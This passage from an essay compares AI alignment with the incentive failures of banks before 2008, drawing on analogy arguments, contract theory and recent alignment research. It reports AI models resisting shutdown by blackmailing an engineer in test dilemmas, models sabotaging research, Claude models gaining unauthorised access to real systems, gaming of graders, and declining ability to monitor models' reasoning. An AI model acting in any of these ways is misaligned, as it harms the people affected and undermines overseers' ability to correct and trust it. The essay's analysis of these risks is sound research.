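m = 1 − q + ρq

If only 1% of income would survive, an extra dollar of profit is worth about 90 cents to the agent when q is 10% and about 50 cents when q is 50%. The score keeps its full value because a common loss does not reduce it. Useful work therefore becomes less attractive as the danger grows, and each agent's neglect gives the others a reason to neglect their work too.

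As in Farhi and Tirole's model, the economy can then settle into a good or a bad equilibrium. With one set of illustrative numbers, agents divert about 3% of their capacity in the good equilibrium and about 87% in the bad one, with an unstable equilibrium at 35%. The owners make things worse because each ignores how buying more AI capacity affects the risk of a common loss. A bank does the same when it borrows without considering what its forced sales would do to others.

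The present danger in this model appears small. When the economist who built it asked leading AI systems for plausible values, their central estimates produced only the good situation, with little diversion. That is weak evidence, because the values are guesses by the kind of system the model describes. The model's result also depends on the agent keeping its score after the common loss. If the loss reduced the score by the same proportion as the profits, the risk of that loss would no longer make useful work less attractive than the unauthorised task, although agents might still divert some capacity. Banks similarly had to choose whether losses would reduce bonuses, and most traders kept theirs after the loans behind them had failed.

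## Where companies and AI systems differ

A trader who keeps his bonus may resemble an AI agent that keeps its score, but this does not make his bank like the AI in other ways. A bank is made up of people, and much of what went wrong before 2008 may have depended on that.

### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy uses something familiar to draw a conclusion about something less familiar. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, break such an argument into parts. The positive analogy is the features both things are known to share, the negative analogy is their known differences, and the neutral analogy is the features of the familiar thing that nobody has checked for in the other. The conclusion is that the less familiar thing also has one of these unchecked features.

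| | Banks | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Managers set a measurable target that omits part of what owners want | Developers set a measurable reward that omits part of what users want |
| Known difference | Staff bring their own careers, consciences and families | Training shapes the system's aims, and developers can copy it |
| Unchecked feature | Lehman's executives raised their own risk limits | A very capable AI would loosen its own limits if it could |

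LaCroix and Bengio take rules of thumb for judging analogies from the philosopher Paul Bartha. An analogy is stronger when there are more similarities and fewer differences between the things compared. Shared causes count for more than shared appearances, and a modest conclusion needs less support than a bold one. The similarities and differences also have to be relevant to the conclusion. A bank's slowness hardly affects whether its staff will exploit a gap in a bonus formula, but it greatly affects whether a regulator can stop them in time.

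LaCroix and Bengio reason from AI to companies. Programs built from handwritten rules did badly at tasks such as translation, and systems that learned from examples did much better. From this they conclude that society might control companies better with broad principles that judges interpret than with precise rules that companies can get around.

Part of LaCroix and Bengio's argument concerns how optimisers treat limits. Suppose a bank's profit rises with leverage up to 40 to 1 and then falls. If the law caps leverage at 30, a profit-maximising bank will choose exactly 30, so any error in the cap becomes an error in the bank's leverage. If the cap is 50, the bank will choose 40 and the cap has no effect. A company therefore gains from the repeal of a rule only if the rule was constraining it, and LaCroix and Bengio take lobbying by large companies as strong evidence that some rules do constrain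 them.

The paper acknowledges that it does not list any negative analogy, meaning the ways in which companies and AI systems differ. This is a serious omission because, by the paper's own rules of thumb, those differences could defeat the argument.

### Why a company is not a superintelligence

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes many differences between companies and a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary, vastly superhuman AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

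Yudkowsky accepts that companies outperform individuals at work they can divide up. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large online crowd that voted on its moves. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, so a company is usually a worse strategist than its smartest employee. Lehman Brothers fits this description, since its chief risk officer and the head of its bond business both saw a danger that the firm did not act on.

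A company's staff also won't do everything that would benefit the company. An executive may pass up a profitable crime because he could go to prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, for example, the company would get most of the benefit while the people who arranged the murder took the legal risk. Yudkowsky concedes that some companies, such as tobacco firms, have treated outsiders psychopathically. But their staff would refuse to be turned into paperclips. This restraint was weak in the mortgage business because the people making bad loans earned more by making them and the harm fell mostly on others.

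Another objection is that companies' choices are inconsistent. Mathematicians and economists have proved that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single quantity. Suppose a bank's New York desk insures a security for $100,000 a year, while its London desk pays $150,000 a year for the same insurance. A hedge fund can buy from New York, sell to London and keep $50,000 a year without risk. The bank loses that amount whatever happens to the security. An agent that met the conditions would never allow this, but Yudkowsky points out that neither companies nor the people in them meet the conditions.

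A paperclip maximiser could also think far faster than a company, run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and improve its own algorithms. Companies depend on human staff, whom they cannot speed up, copy or redesign, and few even run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on how projects will turn out. A two-month head start on its nearest rival might give the AI an overwhelming lead, whereas a company deals with governments and other companies whose people are just as clever and fast.

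Yudkowsky accepts that the comparison can be useful, but he rejects several conclusions people draw from it. Some argue that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than corporations, which we have survived. He replies that a precedent does not make something harmless, particularly when the new thing has powers the old one lacked. The recovery from 2008 shows why a difference in power matters, since it relied on governments and central banks stronger than any bank they rescued. Others say that corporations are the real danger. Yudkowsky considers this a change of subject unless the speaker has already shown that superintelligent AI would be harmless or is very unlikely.

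Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, reaches a similar view with a simple model of how groups find ideas. In the model, the quality of people's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and a company asks several people for ideas and uses the best one. The best idea averages about 115 with ten people, 125 with a hundred, and only 132 with a thousand.

Miles thinks even this is too generous. The model assumes that people think independently and that somebody recognises the best idea. The first assumption failed at UBS, where nearly everyone trusted the same AAA ratings, so asking more people would have added little. Lehman had good advice but ignored it, so the second failed there. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game against a world champion partly through a move that human experts at first took for a mistake. Miles argues that a company would almost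 certainly have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it.

Miles also distinguishes how much work a group does from how quickly it reacts. A company can do a great deal in a year by dividing up its work, but it reacts no faster than the people who make its decisions, and usually more slowly. Miles believes this slowness is a large part of why governments can control companies, though governments are sometimes too slow themselves, as with Citibank's London desk.

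### What defenders of the comparison can reply

The best reply is that the comparison does not require companies to be superintelligent. Bengio and colleagues use it mainly to explain how an optimiser exploits loopholes. They agree that AI could have advantages over people, such as faster communication and many copies working in parallel. On this view, the differences Yudkowsky points out strengthen the warning. If a slow company full of quarrelling people can find gaps in its rules, a faster and more united system should find more.

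The crisis is better evidence about how a capable AI might treat its rules than about whether it would ruin itself. Greater capability would have worsened the harm banks did through skill, but probably prevented some of the harm they did through incompetence. Arrangers tried out CDO designs on the rating agencies' software, and they would have found cheaper pools if they could have searched faster. A more capable UBS, however, would probably have noticed that its super-senior slices were dangerous and sold them.

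Defenders also have an answer to the objection about consistency. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call something an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, much as Dennett would. A robot can be an agent while it is working and a lump of metal when its owner scraps it. A bank easily meets this definition, but that gives us no reason to think it would go to any lengths for profit, and the paperclip maximiser is frightening because it would go to any lengths for paperclips.

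A more modest use of the comparison is to study how people control companies and ask which methods would also work for AI. Miles takes this idea the most seriously, and such a study could draw on a large body of work in law and economics.

### How law and custom complete a contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield start from an ideal that economists call a complete contingent contract, which would state what an agent earns for every possible action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because contract writers cannot foresee everything and courts cannot verify everything. Even a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas. Contract writers also sometimes deliberately leave a question open until they know more.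 Developers who write rewards for AI have much the same problems.

Incomplete contracts usually work well enough between people. Suppose a woman earns a fixed sum for every box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her way. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around the vase because if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract, whereas a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

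Telling the robot never to break vases would not be enough. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people need urgently, the woman will understand that the vase matters less. If the vase is also sacred to those people, the answer is not obvious. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that anyone could build a community's values into a machine as a fixed list. They conjecture that a machine will have to be able to consult people's norms as it works, as the woman does.

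A loan officer's contract need not include a rule that she should turn down a borrower she thinks will lose the house. But such unwritten terms can easily weaken, as they did in New England once the bank began paying loan officers for volume. Employees can also learn the wrong terms from custom. If nobody in an office asks borrowers about their income, a new recruit will learn that the job does not involve asking.

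The robot in the 2018 example has information only about its reward, but today's language models have learned what people object to from an enormous amount of human writing. Their failures more often come from not acting on this information than from lacking it. In the profit experiment, for example, the models acknowledged risks and then played them down.

People bring their own aims to a job, so a company has to pay them to serve its aims. An AI system gets its aims from its developers and should in principle have no conflict with them. A conflict arises when the reward it is trained on differs from what the developers want. A sufficiently capable system might then hide information from them, for example to stop them from correcting the reward.

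Economists' remedies for bad incentives carry over only partly to AI. One is to pay less for results you can measure when something you cannot measure also matters. A school may pay its teachers a fixed salary, because bonuses for test scores would encourage them to neglect creative problem-solving. A developer can likewise weaken an AI's reward for speed if it would encourage the AI to neglect something harder to measure. Another is to sell the business to the agent, who then bears all its gains and losses. The equivalent for an AI would be to give it the full set of human aims, which the developer could not do in the first place.

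### Whose goals the banks served

Even a perfect contract would make an agent serve only the person who wrote it. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In one of their examples, a man builds a program to keep people using a social network, and it makes them more politically polarised. If this result dismays him, the program is not directly aligned. If he finds out and keeps running it anyway, the program is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

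We can apply the same distinction to the banks by treating the shareholders as the operator.

| | Served the shareholders? | Served others? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs cuts its mortgage risk and bets against mortgages | Yes | Not the customers who bought securities that Goldman was betting against |
| UBS buys super-senior slices | No | No, since the Swiss government had to help rescue it |
| The New England bank pays for loan volume | Probably not, and the bank soon stopped | Not the extra borrowers who defaulted |

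Direct alignment can fail when the operator works out what he wants, when he conveys it to the agent, or when the agent turns it into actions. Deutsche Bank's target for return on equity was a poor choice of goal. The New England managers knew they wanted new customers but conveyed this badly by paying a bonus for volume. UBS's traders knew their directors wanted growth without much risk but chose securities that did not provide it.

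Better goals and clearer instructions would have helped UBS's shareholders, but they would not have protected Goldman's customers, because Goldman was already doing what its shareholders would have wanted. Protecting outsiders requires laws, taxes or social norms. Korinek and Balwit note that social norms affect a company only through the people who work for it, because only they can feel shame. A bank that replaces its loan officers with software may lose that restraint.

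### Which differences raise the danger and which lower it

| | Bank | AI system | Effect on the danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Acts at human speed | Can act much faster | Raises it |
| Copying | Has to hire and train each person | Can run as many copies as there are computers for | Raises it |
| Unity | Staff have different aims | Copies may share one aim | Raises it if the aim is bad |
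| Testing | Nobody can rerun 2006 | Developers can repeat a situation thousands of times | Lowers it |
| Inspection | Investigators read emails and minutes | Developers can also examine internal activity | Lowers it |
| Correction | Managers change pay, rules or staff | Developers retrain the system itself | Lowers it |

Speed is probably the clearest danger, because most controls on banks depend on people having days or months to react. The danger from copies of a model acting together is less certain. In the experiment with AI consultancies, agents running on the same model ignored one another's warnings, so copies do not automatically work together well. Copying also has a benefit, since a developer who corrects a model can correct every copy.

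A lending program is easier to test for discrimination than a loan officer. A regulator who suspects an officer can examine only the decisions that officer has made, but can submit the same application to a program a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name or address. Korinek and Balwit suggest that this makes it possible to enforce rules that were hard to enforce on people. A bank that cared only about profit would have less room to misbehave if the law required its software to pass such tests.

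Developers can also correct an AI much faster than anyone can reform a bank. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to retrain a model to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training. The best methods reduced each fault, also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

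But researchers already knew how to measure the faults. UBS could not have corrected its CDO desk this way in 2006, because its risk reports showed nothing wrong.

Inspection may also become harder as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers are therefore working on tools that examine a model's internal activity directly. People investigating a bank have no such tool, but few bankers can plan a complicated deal entirely in their heads.

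### Whether current models have one fixed goal

The paperclip maximiser has one fixed aim, whereas developers train current models by scoring them on many tasks, and some also train them on written principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, describes in 20,000 words the values and character the company wants Claude to have (discussed by Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*).

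Such documents can affect which values a model learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values because they had first been trained on different written principles. So we can't tell what a model will pursue just from how developers scored it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested what makes good behaviour carry over to new situations. They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training, then measured how often each one misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, the model learned from emails that an engineer was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

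| Extra training | Misbehaved in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI behaving well in near-copies of the tests | 15% |
| A similar amount, but the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice resembled the tests least, but training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely copied them. The model trained on the advice also did best in a broader check of behaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

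Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, also helped. In one experiment, they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether these methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward if its training encouraged that, and they do not believe the methods would.

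Other results suggest that the models' values were not very unified. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Their good behaviour seems to have depended partly on whether they saw themselves as Claude. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that much training generalized poorly, and whose successes were on older models and a limited set of tests.

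Current models are therefore poor examples of an agent with one fixed goal, but that does not make them safe. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". Such a model can have a different goal every hour and pursue each one too hard. It is more like a CDO desk trying to complete its next deal than a bank with a long-term plan.

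Further training might also make models' goals more consistent. The late version of o3 described earlier tended to side with its grader across many kinds of task, and if that tendency grew strong enough, pleasing the grader could become a single goal. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.
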